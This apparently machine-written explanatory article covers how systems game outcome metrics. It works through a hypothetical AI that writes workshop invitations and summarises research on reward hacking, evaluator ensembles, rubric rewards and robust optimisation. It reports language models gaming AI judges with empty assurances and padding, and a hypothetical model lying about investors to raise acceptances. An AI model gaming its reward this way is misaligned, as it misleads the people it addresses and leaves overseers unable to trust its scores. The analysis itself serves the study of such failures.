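# Gaming of outcome metrics by systems that can influence the outcome

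## Outcome metrics, proxy counts and what gaming them means

An outcome metric scores a person, an organisation or a computer program by counting real-world events, such as sales, job placements or votes. Gaming the metric means raising the count in ways that do not serve the metric's purpose or that undermine it. The problem is more awkward when the scored party can also influence the event. For example, a salesperson is scored on the buyer's decision and can influence it by talking to the buyer. Language models can now be in the same position, because they write to people and developers can train them on what those people do next.

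In a hypothetical case, a small-business association runs a Saturday bookkeeping workshop, and a language model writes the invitations. The workshop would help some people on the mailing list and waste the others' Saturday. The organiser wants to fill the room with people whom the workshop helps, but she has no practical way to observe help, so she scores the model on a number. She could count accepted invitations, or she could average three tallies: messages sent, opened and answered. All figures given for this case are also invented.

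The language model here is the system, the program whose behaviour someone chooses or trains to raise a number, called the metric. The true goal is what the organiser wants, which is to help people. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) represents the goal and the metric as functions of the state of the world, where G(s) is the true value of a state s and M(s) is its measured value. The person in charge has to act on M because she does not know G.

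A hard outcome is a discrete event that somebody can check from a record, such as an accepted invitation. A proxy count is a tally of something that people expect to go along with the true goal, such as messages sent, opened or answered. The weighted mean of these counts is an averaged proxy score. (Much of the technical literature uses "proxy" more broadly, for any stand-in for the true goal, including accepted invitations.) *Performance Measurement and Evaluation* (2011), a glossary from the US Government Accountability Office, draws a similar line for public programmes. It separates a programme's activities, and the products and services it delivers, from the results of those products and services. Sending messages is an activity, while an acceptance is an early result, since nobody has learned any bookkeeping yet. The glossary also describes impact evaluation, which compares what happened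 with an estimate of what would have happened without the programme. A count of acceptances leaves out that comparison, so a system can score well by inviting people who would have come anyway.

Gaming a metric can raise the score without advancing the true goal. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a revision to a model's standing instructions that raised its pass rate with an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revision had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the model's precision at identifying defects, its actual task, did not change. Gaming also need not be deliberate. Wahi points out that an optimiser can exploit a flaw in a score without understanding it, just by keeping whatever scores well.

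### Two senses of "hard"

Calling an outcome "hard" credits it with two qualities, and an outcome can have one without the other. The first is a quality of the record. In finance, Liberti and Petersen (2019), in *Information*, call information hard when it is quantitative, easy to store and independent of how it was collected. An outcome that is hard in this sense is difficult to forge or dispute. The second quality is how close the event itself is to what somebody wants.

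Job programmes call an outcome "hard" when a record can confirm it, and they often hope that it is also close to the programme's purpose. *Measuring Soft Outcomes and Distance Travelled*, a review by the Institute for Employment Studies in Britain, lists the numbers of people entering jobs or gaining qualifications as hard outcomes. It also reports a growing recognition that these numbers alone cannot show whether a project as a whole succeeded. A person can start a job and lose it within a week, for example. One way to address this is to count a later event. *Outcomes map employment and training* (2018), from the British charity consultancy NPC, includes among its hard outcomes a first job of 16 hours or more a week for 13 continuous weeks. A payroll can confirm 13 weeks of work about as well as one day, and 13 weeks is a good deal closer to what the programme is for.

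A medical outcome can be recorded accurately and still depend on somebody's judgement. *Middle meningeal artery embolization for chronic subdural hematoma* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares four randomised trials of a procedure that blocks an artery feeding slow bleeds beneath the skull. One trial, EMBOLISE, counted repeat operations within 90 days. Of the patients who had the procedure, 4.1% had a repeat operation, compared with 11.3% of those who did not. The records of whether an operation took place are probably accurate, but the trial was open-label, meaning that doctors and patients knew who had received the procedure, and doctors decide whether to operate again. Yang and colleagues label this endpoint "clinical decision-driven" and rate its risk of bias as moderate. They give a somewhat better rating to EMPROTECT, in which a committee judged the scans without knowing which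 treatment patients had received.

An accepted invitation has the same structure as the repeat operation. The mail server records each acceptance, the system cannot accept on anyone's behalf, and two auditors would count the same total. But the total does not show whether the people who accepted should have been invited.

Suppose the list holds 100 people and the workshop suits 40 of them. Honest invitations bring 35 acceptances, 30 from people it suits and 5 from people it does not. The system then starts describing the workshop as a chance to meet investors, and acceptances rise to 72, with 32 from suited people and 40 from the rest. If the organiser values each suited guest at +1 and each unsuited guest at −1, the score on the true goal falls from 25 to −8 while the metric more than doubles. An audit would not detect the problem, because all 72 acceptances are real.

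*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a general reason for this. A score reduces a complex goal to one number, so quite different behaviours can earn the same reward. Checkable rewards, such as unit tests for computer code, are narrow, although Wang, Tian and colleagues note that people often assume they are robust against gaming. A checker that tests only the final answer does not assess how the model reached it, just as a count of acceptances does not record what the invitation claimed.

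### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is the usual name for the tendency of metrics to stop working under pressure. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, held that a pattern found in past data tends to break down once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In the popular version, a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. Under Campbell's law, a related principle, the more a society uses a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". Manheim and Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into four mechanisms, all of which could affect the workshop.

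The regressional variant is the mildest. In it, the metric M equals the true value G plus noise X with mean zero, so selecting for a high M selects for both a high G and a high X. If G and X are independent and normally distributed, with variances v and w, then a draft whose metric is d above average has an expected true value only d × v/(v + w) above average. If the variances are equal, half of the lead is due to luck on average. An organiser who tries fifty drafts and keeps the one with the most acceptances is therefore selecting partly for luck, such as a draft having gone out in a good week.

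She should still pick it, since it remains her best choice, but this depends on how the errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reports that selection stays useful when the goal has a heavier tail than the error, which roughly means that extreme successes are more common than extreme errors. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, hard selection becomes useless and at worst lowers the true goal.

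The extremal variant concerns metric values that nobody has yet observed. A relation that holds across ordinary cases may fail at extreme values, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design tolerance. Among everyday drafts, the one that more people accept may well be clearer. But the workshop suits 40 people in 100, so if 95 accept, something other than the draft's clarity must be persuading some of them.

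In the causal variant, somebody acts on the metric, or on one of its causes, in a way that stops it from tracking the goal. Suppose the organiser notices that people who are a good fit tend to reply within an hour. If she then has the system press everybody for a fast reply, she can no longer use reply speed to judge fit.

The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. Manheim and Garrabrant include here the cobra effect, named after a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that supposedly led people to breed cobras. In their model, an incentive gives an agent a reason to care about the metric, and the agent then changes a cause of the metric that was constant or unexamined when the regulator chose the metric. The accuracy of the invitations fits this description rather well. A system rewarded for acceptances can change it, but it hardly varied while a conscientious secretary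 wrote the invitations, so nobody could have learned from past records how much acceptances depended on it.

### Reward hacking

Machine-learning researchers call the corresponding failure reward hacking, after the reward in reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number (the reward), and the model is adjusted to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Training can therefore reinforce a bad method that scores well, unless the score also depends on how the result was achieved.

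Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define reward hacking as what happens when optimising an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Their formal test compares policies, a policy being a complete rule for how the system behaves. Let J_M(π) be the score that policy π can expect on the metric, and J_G(π) its expected value on the true goal. The metric is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

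J_M(π) < J_M(π′) and J_G(π) > J_G(π′),

so that a move from π to π′ raises the metric and lowers the goal. Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms of equal worth. Reward it for two of the rooms and no such pair exists. Reward it for the attic alone and one does: cleaning the attic beats cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen on the metric, and loses by one room to two on the goal.

The honest invitations and the ones about investors are such a pair for the count of acceptances. A pair for the averaged score is just as easy to find, since the system can send everybody three times as many messages. Skalse and colleagues prove the much stronger result that, once the set of policies includes every randomised one, a metric is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true goal does or one of the two is constant. Acceptances and averages both fail this demanding standard,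 so it doesn't help in choosing between them. One can be better than the other only in degree, either because the system can do less harm while the number rises or because it has to search harder to find the harmful policy.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more usable test, which compares the optimised system with its own starting point. A metric may correlate with the true goal across the system's initial behaviour, but optimisation can break that correlation and leave the true goal less well met than before. For the organiser, the baseline would be the invitations the model wrote before it received any rewards.

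Optimisation pressure is the common term for how hard someone pursues the metric, whether in training steps, candidate drafts or rounds of revision. Wahi compares training with picking the best-scoring of many drafts and with rewriting the model's standing instructions, and all three can exploit the same flaw in a score.

### The case for the accepted invitation, and the case against

The case for using acceptances, the hard outcome, is that the system can't raise the count through activity alone, because another person has to say yes. The system alone decides how many messages to send, so it can inflate that count at will. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* describes a similar problem in an academic department that maximises its publication count and ends up flooding journals with variations of the same paper. On this view, a single checked outcome is better than an average of three terms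 when the system can freely raise one of them and can raise the other two with little more than a tempting subject line and an easy question.

A supporter of the average might reply that three numbers cover more of the true goal than one, and some theory supports this. Neth examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which resources are limited and the metric tracks only some of the features that matter. As optimisation approaches the metric's maximum, every feature it omits falls to its lowest possible value. In Neth's small example, the true goal is happiness plus beauty, the constraint is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and the metric is happiness alone. A world that starts with 3 units of each, a total of 6, ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. A world that starts with 2 of each gains slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, so the damage depends on the starting point. *Reward Hacking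 as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) proves a related result, that under its axioms AI agents put too little effort into any dimension of quality that the evaluation does not cover.

The reply works only if the extra numbers cover something that the first one missed. The sent, opened and answered counts all leave out how well the guest fits the workshop. Neth makes the same point about sets of proxies in general, which can still miss features that nobody can measure. The three counts may also share an error, and averaging them would not remove it. Distortion, the gap between what raises a metric and what raises the true goal, matters more than the number of counts, and adding counts may not reduce it.

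The case against the hard outcome starts from the same fact about control. If the score rises only when a person says yes, the system is rewarded for whatever persuades her, and a false claim may work as well as a true one. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) offers some experimental support for this worry. It found that models trained only to shift a listener's belief came to fabricate more evidence. An average that gives heavy weight to messages sent encourages spam, which wastes a minute or so of a recipient's time, far less than the Saturday she could lose to a misleading invitation.

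The two views lead to different predictions about the same workshop. If the case for the hard outcome is right, a system trained on acceptances should bring in better-suited guests than one trained on the average. If the case against it is right, that system should fill more seats, but with people who would have stayed at home if they had known what the workshop was.

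## What averaging several proxies removes and what it leaves

Averaging several counts gives wider coverage. It also reduces noise, even when all the counts track the same thing. If a holiday lowers one count in the same week that an automatic mail scanner raises another, the errors partly cancel in the mean. Averaging removes less noise when the errors tend to move together.

### The arithmetic of an average

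Suppose that J scores each equal the true value plus an error. The scores must share a common scale, since otherwise several hundred messages sent would swamp a few dozen answers. Let each error have mean zero and variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between two errors, averaged over all pairs. The error of the average is the sum of the J errors divided by J, so its variance is 1/J² times the sum of their variances and covariances. There are J variances of σ² each, and J(J − 1) covariances (each pair counts twice), which average ρσ². Hence

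Var(average error) = (1/J²) × [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If five scores each have error variance σ² and their errors are uncorrelated, their average has an error variance of 0.2σ². If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6, that variance is 0.68σ², so most of the benefit of averaging is lost.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) applies this formula to panels of AI judges and converts it into an effective number of judges, J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ). Five judges whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation hardly helps, because the variance of the average never falls below ρσ². Even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than 1.7 independent judges. A correlation of 0.6 is close to a measured value, since Afrin and Shihab found an effective size of about 1.5 for a panel of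 four real models, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.56.

### What a search does with the remaining error

When a system writes K drafts and keeps the highest-scoring one, that draft's score tends to overstate its true value, as in the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. Variance doesn't capture this because it describes the error of a typical draft, not the selected one. The overstatement (score minus true value) is at most the largest of the K errors.

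Afrin and Shihab put a ceiling on its expected size, provided the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. Let v be the variance proxy of the averaged error, a number that limits how heavy its tails are and equals the variance if the error is normal. For any positive λ, the exponential of λ times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials for all K errors, and each of those has an expected value of at most exp(λ²v/2). Taking logarithms bounds the expected largest error by (log K)/λ + λv/2. The choice of λ that makes this smallest gives

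expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K),

with the natural logarithm. The formula leaves out constant offsets. A judge who marks every draft three points too high inflates the winner's score but does not change which draft wins.

With σ = 1 and normal errors, the ceilings are as follows.

| Scores averaged | Error variance | Ceiling for 100 drafts | Ceiling for 10,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1.00 | 3.0 | 4.3 |
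| Five, errors correlated at 0.6 | 0.68 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Five, errors independent | 0.20 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

These are ceilings, and in Afrin and Shihab's simulations the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the ceiling. Still, the table shows that extra search can easily cancel the benefit of extra scores. Searching about 870 drafts with five correlated scores has the same ceiling as searching 100 drafts with one score, and a language model can generate the other 770 drafts with very little compute.

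### Errors that disagreement cannot reveal

An organiser can't rule out correlated errors by checking that her judges agree, because disagreement reflects only the errors they don't share. Suppose each judge's error is a shared part c plus an individual part u, all independent of one another. Averaging over J judges divides the variance of u by J but leaves the variance of c unchanged. The expected disagreement, meaning the average squared distance of the judges from their own mean, is (J − 1)/J times the variance of u and does not depend on c.

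For the five judges with ρ = 0.6 and σ = 1, the expected disagreement is 0.32 and the variance of the average error is 0.68. Five independent judges disagree much more, with an expected disagreement of 0.8, but their average is more reliable because the variance of its error is only 0.2.

No statistic computed from the judges' scores alone can reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose all five judges give an invitation 8 out of 10. The invitation may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all five judges may overrate flattering invitations by 3. The scores are the same in both cases. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general by showing that adding any amount to a candidate's true quality and subtracting the same amount from every judge's error on that candidate leaves every score unchanged. Finding a shared error therefore requires either an outside check or an extra assumption about how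 the judges err.

A stronger AI judge is a common outside check. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades each answer twice, once with the judge used in training and once with a stronger judge from another model family, and treats the gap between the scores as a sign of reward hacking. It also warns that the stronger judge is not ground truth. Afrin and Shihab show that if the outside judge is wrong about an answer, subtracting its score from every panel member's score makes the whole panel look wrong by the same amount, as a shared error would.

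Two outside judges with unrelated errors would solve this particular problem, but they may be hard to find. The two judges that Afrin and Shihab compared had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of them must be a poor guide to open-ended quality.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the difficulty by planting a known bias in the judge, so they can observe when training starts to exploit it. This works well in an experiment, but an organiser with an ordinary panel doesn't know which biases her judges have.

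### Experiments with averaged judges

Averaging helps when a system only selects among candidates. Afrin and Shihab had a very small model write up to 32 answers to each of a set of GSM8K problems, then compared the answers picked by a panel of five judges with those picked by one judge. Using the panel's average raised the share of correct picks by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it reduced overstatement more clearly. None of the five alternatives they tried, such as taking the panel's lowest score or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, chose reliably better answers than the plain mean. But the model solved only 3% of the problems, so there were few correct answers to find.

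An older experiment also found that combining proxies helps, but only up to a point. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's output. They pretrained five copies of a model with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times on the preference data. This let them compare an ensemble of five reward models from separate pretraining runs with an ensemble of five that shared one run.

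Each ensemble picked the best of up to 64 summaries of a Reddit post, and a larger reward model compared the picks with summaries from the starting model. At the largest size tested, picks by a single reward model won 85.3% of comparisons on average, compared with 87.3% for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for the one with separate pretraining. The variance formula predicts this order if separate pretraining makes errors less correlated, and Eisenstein and colleagues did find that reward models from different pretraining runs agreed less.

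Eisenstein and colleagues then trained language models against the averaged reward, and several problems remained. About 8% of the answers in the assistant preference data were formatted as lists, compared with roughly 50% of answers after training. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims contains fewer errors. The reward models in the ensemble all rewarded these patterns, so their average did too. The researchers suggest that training moves the outputs far from the preference data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

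Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, saw a more dramatic failure with newer models as judges. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on GSM8K without scoring it against the correct answers. Instead, they gave an evaluator model each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log probability of "Yes". When the model served as its own evaluator, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. By then the solutions were full of empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

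Rentschler and Roberts next averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the model being trained and fixed versions of three models from other developers. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy on GSM8K still collapsed as the averaged reward rose. The model had learned stock phrases that most of the evaluators rewarded. All four evaluators were small, and one was the model being trained, so a stronger and more varied panel might have delayed the collapse.

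An outside check on a small fraction of the problems did work. When the evaluator saw the correct answer for 10% of the training prompts, accuracy remained stable, and at 1% it slipped only slightly. Checking one case in a hundred is practical in many settings. But the check relied on maths problems having an answer key, and nobody has one for questions such as whether a workshop will suit a particular shopkeeper.

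### Rubrics

A rubric reward is similar to the organiser's averaged score. A rubric lists criteria for a good answer, an AI judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on medical and science questions, with one judge supplying the reward. Three stronger models marked the same answers against the same rubrics, for evaluation only. At regular intervals, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share, by rubric weight, all three stronger models rejected.

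With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The better judge made a large difference, but a fair number of the new credits were still undeserved.

The two judges also made a nearly identical mix of mistakes, although the weak one gave about seven times as many undeserved credits. About a third of the undeserved credits went to answers that met only part of a compound criterion. Another third were for something the answer had left unstated, and the rest were for a loosely related point in place of the specific one. On a panel, these two judges would probably share many errors, although a similar mix of mistakes does not prove that they err on the same answers.

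Even the stronger judge could not make up for gaps in the rubric. Judges using the rubric rated the trained model above the original, while judges comparing the answers without a rubric rated it below. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The shared error comes from the rubric, so averaging over more judges using the same rubric would not remove it.

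*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of the problem to summing criteria. In a weighted sum, an answer that omits an urgent referral can regain the lost points by adding easy advice that nobody asked for. In the study, a small model was trained on medical rubrics. Its coverage of detailed rubric criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness score, based on doctor-written criteria not used in training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

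The incentive was visible before any training, when naming an extra item in an answer raised the reward by 7.3 points and deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Their full method also cancels a group's credit when the answer contains a named failure, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on appropriateness and 35.0 on coverage, beating the plain sum on both, but its appropriateness score remained well below the untrained model's.

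### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

The ceilings in the table hold only for errors with fairly thin tails. Under a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution, the chance of an error above x might fall only as 1/x⁴, far more slowly than under a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that such errors can make the metric and the goal negatively correlated among the top scorers, even when the error is independent of the goal.

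With the 1/x⁴ tail, an error known to exceed x averages 4x/3, so the average excess over x grows with x. Suppose a draft needs a score of 12 to be selected. A draft with a true value of 3 needs an error of at least 9. Such errors average 12, for an average total score of 15. A worthless draft needs an error of at least 12, and such errors average 16. Among the selected drafts, the worthless ones therefore score higher on average. With normal errors, the average excess shrinks as the threshold rises, so the worthless drafts would score lower on average.

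El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if a metric with power-law error correlates with the goal at 0.9, choosing fewer than about the top half of candidates can be counterproductive. Choosing the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. They also simulate a recommender whose suggestions shift the user's tastes, using a metric that underestimates this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, the metric and the goal correlated at 0.8. The version that scored best on the metric had a true value of 986, while the highest true value among the versions was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not treat this toy model as compelling evidence, but it resembles a system that influences the person whose response it is scored on.

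Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising as selection becomes stricter, although its correlation with the metric falls to zero. They call this case benign. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mostly where the true value is small, and strict selection drives the expected goal to its minimum. With a tail parameter of 3, doubling an already high selection threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter of its previous value. Misleading invitations may well have this kind of dependence, since a dull or unsuitable event leaves the most room for exaggeration.

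Majka and El-Mhamdi expect that combining several proxies would help with heavy-tailed errors, but they leave this to future work. Standard probability theory suggests that averaging helps only partly. If one judge in five overrates a draft by 100 points, the mean still rises by 20. For independent errors with the 1/x⁴ tail, averaging five scores makes errors above any given very large size about 125 times rarer, but the tail keeps the same shape, so a long enough search will still find them. A median would be little affected by one judge's extreme error, but it would not remove an error that three of the five share.

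### Training against the worst plausible proxy

A more cautious designer could plan for the scores being wrong, most simply by using the panel's lowest score instead of the mean. This protects against one judge overrating a draft, but if all the judges overrate a draft because it is flattering, the lowest score is also too high.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider a much larger set of possibilities. They start from a single proxy and a reference policy, meaning the system's behaviour before optimisation. They then consider every reward that correlates with the proxy at a chosen level r under that policy, including rewards that nobody has written down, and train the system to do as well as possible under the worst of them. With rewards standardised so that the reference policy scores zero, the training objective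 becomes

r × P − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − P²).

Here P is the new policy's expected proxy reward, and χ² measures how far its behaviour has moved from the reference policy. Suppose r is 0.6 and the proxy reward rises to P = 1. If χ² is also 1, the penalty is zero and the worst-case gain is 0.6. If the system reaches the same proxy reward through behaviour much further from the reference policy, with χ² = 5, the worst case is 0.6 − 0.8 × 2 = −1, which is worse than not optimising. Training a system this way on invitations would favour ones fairly close to what the conscientious secretary used to write. This gives some protection even against an error that every count shares, which averaging the counts does not.

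Liu and colleagues tested the method in five environments, including traffic control and a simulated pandemic. Its worst-case results were better than those of the method from *Correlated Proxies*, which also penalises departures from the reference policy. In the language-model environment they also tried a reward-model ensemble, which improved the true reward only a little over the reference policy and did worse in the worst case. The new method's worst-case advantage is less impressive because it trains directly for the worst case, but it also remained competitive on the true reward. It has two drawbacks. Someone has to choose r without knowing the true goal, and too broad a set of possible rewards can make the system overcautious, so that it might never try an honest new invitation that would have worked better.

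### Which invitation counts share an error

In the workshop example, suppose the drafts range from plain to flattering. Praise in the subject line persuades more people to open the message, and a false mention of investors persuades more of them to answer. Neither makes the workshop suit anybody better, so the opened and answered counts are inflated for the same drafts. The number of messages sent does not depend on the wording. If the errors in the opened and answered counts correlate at 0.8, and the sent count's error correlates with neither, the mean correlation over the three pairs is about 0.27. Averaging the three counts then reduces error about as much as averaging two independent ones, assuming equal error variances.

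Averaging the three counts helps less once the system can also choose how many messages to send. Sending three times as many messages will usually bring more opens and more answers, so all three counts rise together. If each pair of errors correlates at 0.8, the three counts are worth only about 1.2 independent ones. The organiser could divide opens and answers by the number of messages sent, which would remove most of the effect of volume but none of the effect of flattery.

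The same false claim about investors also increases accepted invitations, so adding them to the average as a fourth count would not expose the claim. She needs a source whose judgement the message cannot sway, such as a bookkeeper who compares each draft with the workshop's programme, or a few guests she phones on the Monday after.

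## When a single outcome beats an average of proxies

Suppose the organiser has no such source and must choose between counting acceptances and averaging her three counts. Economists study a similar choice in bonus pay, where an employer cannot measure what she wants from a worker and pays for something measurable instead. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, took the theme from the title of Steven Kerr's 1975 article, "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". Holmstrom and Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, formalised the problem by giving the worker several tasks at once. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, then used a multitask model to describe any performance measure by its distortion and its risk.

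### Baker's model

In the model, a system can put effort into several actions, where aᵢ is the effort on action i and a = (a₁, a₂, …). Each unit of effort on action i adds fᵢ to the true goal and gᵢ to the metric, so the total value is f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …, and the metric is g·a plus noise. Effort costs ½|a|², where |a|² is the sum of the squared efforts, so each further unit of an action costs more than the one before. The organiser chooses b, the reward per point of the metric.

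The system picks the efforts that maximise b(g·a) − ½|a|². A little more of action i earns bgᵢ per unit and costs aᵢ per unit, so the system adds effort until the two are equal, which gives

a = bg.

The true goal f does not appear in this result. The organiser can make the system work harder by raising b, but the mix of actions depends only on the metric.

With a = bg, the value created, net of the cost of effort, is b(f·g) − ½b²|g|². This is largest when b = (f·g)/|g|², and the best attainable value is then

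½(f·g)²/|g|².

If f and g are two arrows with an angle θ between them, the formula equals ½|f|² × cos²θ. A perfect metric would point the same way as f and yield ½|f|². Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, treats cos²θ as the share of that amount that an imperfect metric preserves. The angle is therefore the measure of distortion in this model. The length of g doesn't matter, because an organiser whose metric gives ten times as many points can pay a tenth as much for each.

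Noise is a separate problem if the system is risk-averse, because it makes the reward unpredictable and somebody has to compensate the system for that. Budde's formula then has |g|² + rσ² in the denominator, where σ² is the variance of the noise and r measures risk aversion. If the system is risk-neutral, r is zero and the noise term drops out.

Gibbons concludes that alignment matters more than noise, and he warns against choosing a metric just because it correlates with the goal. A firm's earnings and share price may both rise and fall with the business cycle, yet a manager paid on earnings has a reason to neglect long-term work. Opened messages and well-suited guests might both peak in January, when many owners do their accounts, but rewarding opens would still not train the system to identify whom the workshop suits.

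### The workshop as three actions

Suppose the system can honestly match invitations to people the workshop suits, use misleading wording, or send more messages. A unit of matching adds 1 to the true goal, a unit of misleading wording subtracts 1, and sending more messages has no effect, so f = (1, −1, 0). For acceptances, let g = (1, k, 0.2), where a unit of matching gains 1 acceptance and a unit of misleading wording gains k. For the averaged proxies, let g = (0.3, 0, 1), because that score depends mostly on the number of messages sent.

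The proxies have f·g = 0.3 and |g|² = 1.09, so their best value is ½ × 0.09/1.09 = 0.041. Acceptances have f·g = 1 − k and |g|² = 1.04 + k². The table shows the efforts that result when the organiser sets the best b for each metric.

| Metric | Honest matching | Misleading wording | Volume | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged proxies | 0.08 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.041 |
| Acceptances, k = 0.5 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.097 |
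| Acceptances, k = 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.012 |

A metric that rewarded only matching would yield 0.5, so none of these is good. Acceptances yield more than twice as much as the proxies at k = 0.5 but less than a third as much at k = 0.8. The ranking flips near k = 0.65, so the single outcome is better only when misleading wording gains less than about two-thirds as many acceptances as the same effort spent on honest matching.

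The figures favour acceptances because they are based on the assumption that the organiser knows k and weakens the reward when k is high, from b = 0.39 at k = 0.5 to b = 0.12 at k = 0.8. If she sets b = 0.39 because she believes k is 0.5, but it is 0.8, the net value is about −0.05, which is worse than offering no reward. Above k = 1, any positive reward for acceptances does harm.

These figures also favor the proxies, because they are calculated as if misleading wording did not raise the averaged score. A false mention of investors would probably bring in more answers. If a unit of misleading wording adds 0.2 to the averaged score, the proxies' best value falls from 0.041 to 0.004, and acceptances stay ahead until k reaches about 0.87.

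The ranking also depends on how much harm each action does. With the original proxies, a harm of 0.1 per unit of volume, for the time that spam wastes, moves the flip from 0.65 to about 0.74. Doubling the harm of misleading wording moves it down to about 0.35. An organiser who thinks a wasted Saturday does twice as much harm as a useful one does good should be much quicker to distrust acceptances.

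Budde adds that the angle ranks metrics correctly only when the actions are equally hard and work on one does not make another easier or harder. In his example, a metric rewards two tasks equally although only one of them has any value. Going by the angle, the metric would preserve half of the attainable value. But work on either task makes the other easier, so the ideal plan includes some of both, and the metric actually preserves three-quarters.

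In the workshop, such an interaction could do harm, because a system that has learned a lot about a shopkeeper may find it easier both to match her honestly and to mislead her. If each unit of either action lowers the marginal cost of the other by half a unit, both metrics do worse, and the point where their ranking flips falls to about 0.55.

A language model does not get tired, so the cost of effort needs another interpretation. It could represent a training penalty on departures from the model's original behaviour. It could also be a limit on |a|. The system then goes to the limit in the direction of g, and the organiser gets a value proportional to cos θ. The flip still occurs at 0.65.

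Jobs differ widely in how much a worker can gain by misleading somebody. Gibbons cites a firm that installs car windscreens, where output rose after it switched from salaries to pay per piece. Installers can't install more windscreens by misleading somebody, so k is close to zero. At the car-repair shops of the American retailer Sears, mechanics earned a share of the profit on repairs that customers authorised. They misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. Salespeople at the credit-report firm Dun & Bradstreet earned commission only if a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before, and lawsuits accused them of overstating customers' past usage to sell larger subscriptions. An authorised repair and a signed subscription are both hard outcomes, but in both cases the seller knew more than the customer. These cases show that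 k can be large, but Gibbons gives no figures from which to estimate it.

### Effort goes where points are cheapest

In Baker's model, each action gets harder the more of it the system does, so the system spreads its effort. The result can be more lopsided when actions compete for one fixed budget. Suppose component i of a weighted sum has weight wᵢ, and raising it by one point takes cᵢ units of computing. Each unit of computing then adds wᵢ/cᵢ to the total score, so the system does best by putting all its computing into the component with the highest ratio.

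Suppose a point on the sent count takes 1 unit of effort and a point on the answered count, honestly earned, takes 5. With equal weights and 100 units of effort available, the system can gain 100 points by sending or 20 by earning answers, so it only sends. Doubling the weight on answers raises the 20 to 40, and the system still only sends. Once the organiser makes answers count more than five times as much as sending, the system puts all its effort into earning answers.

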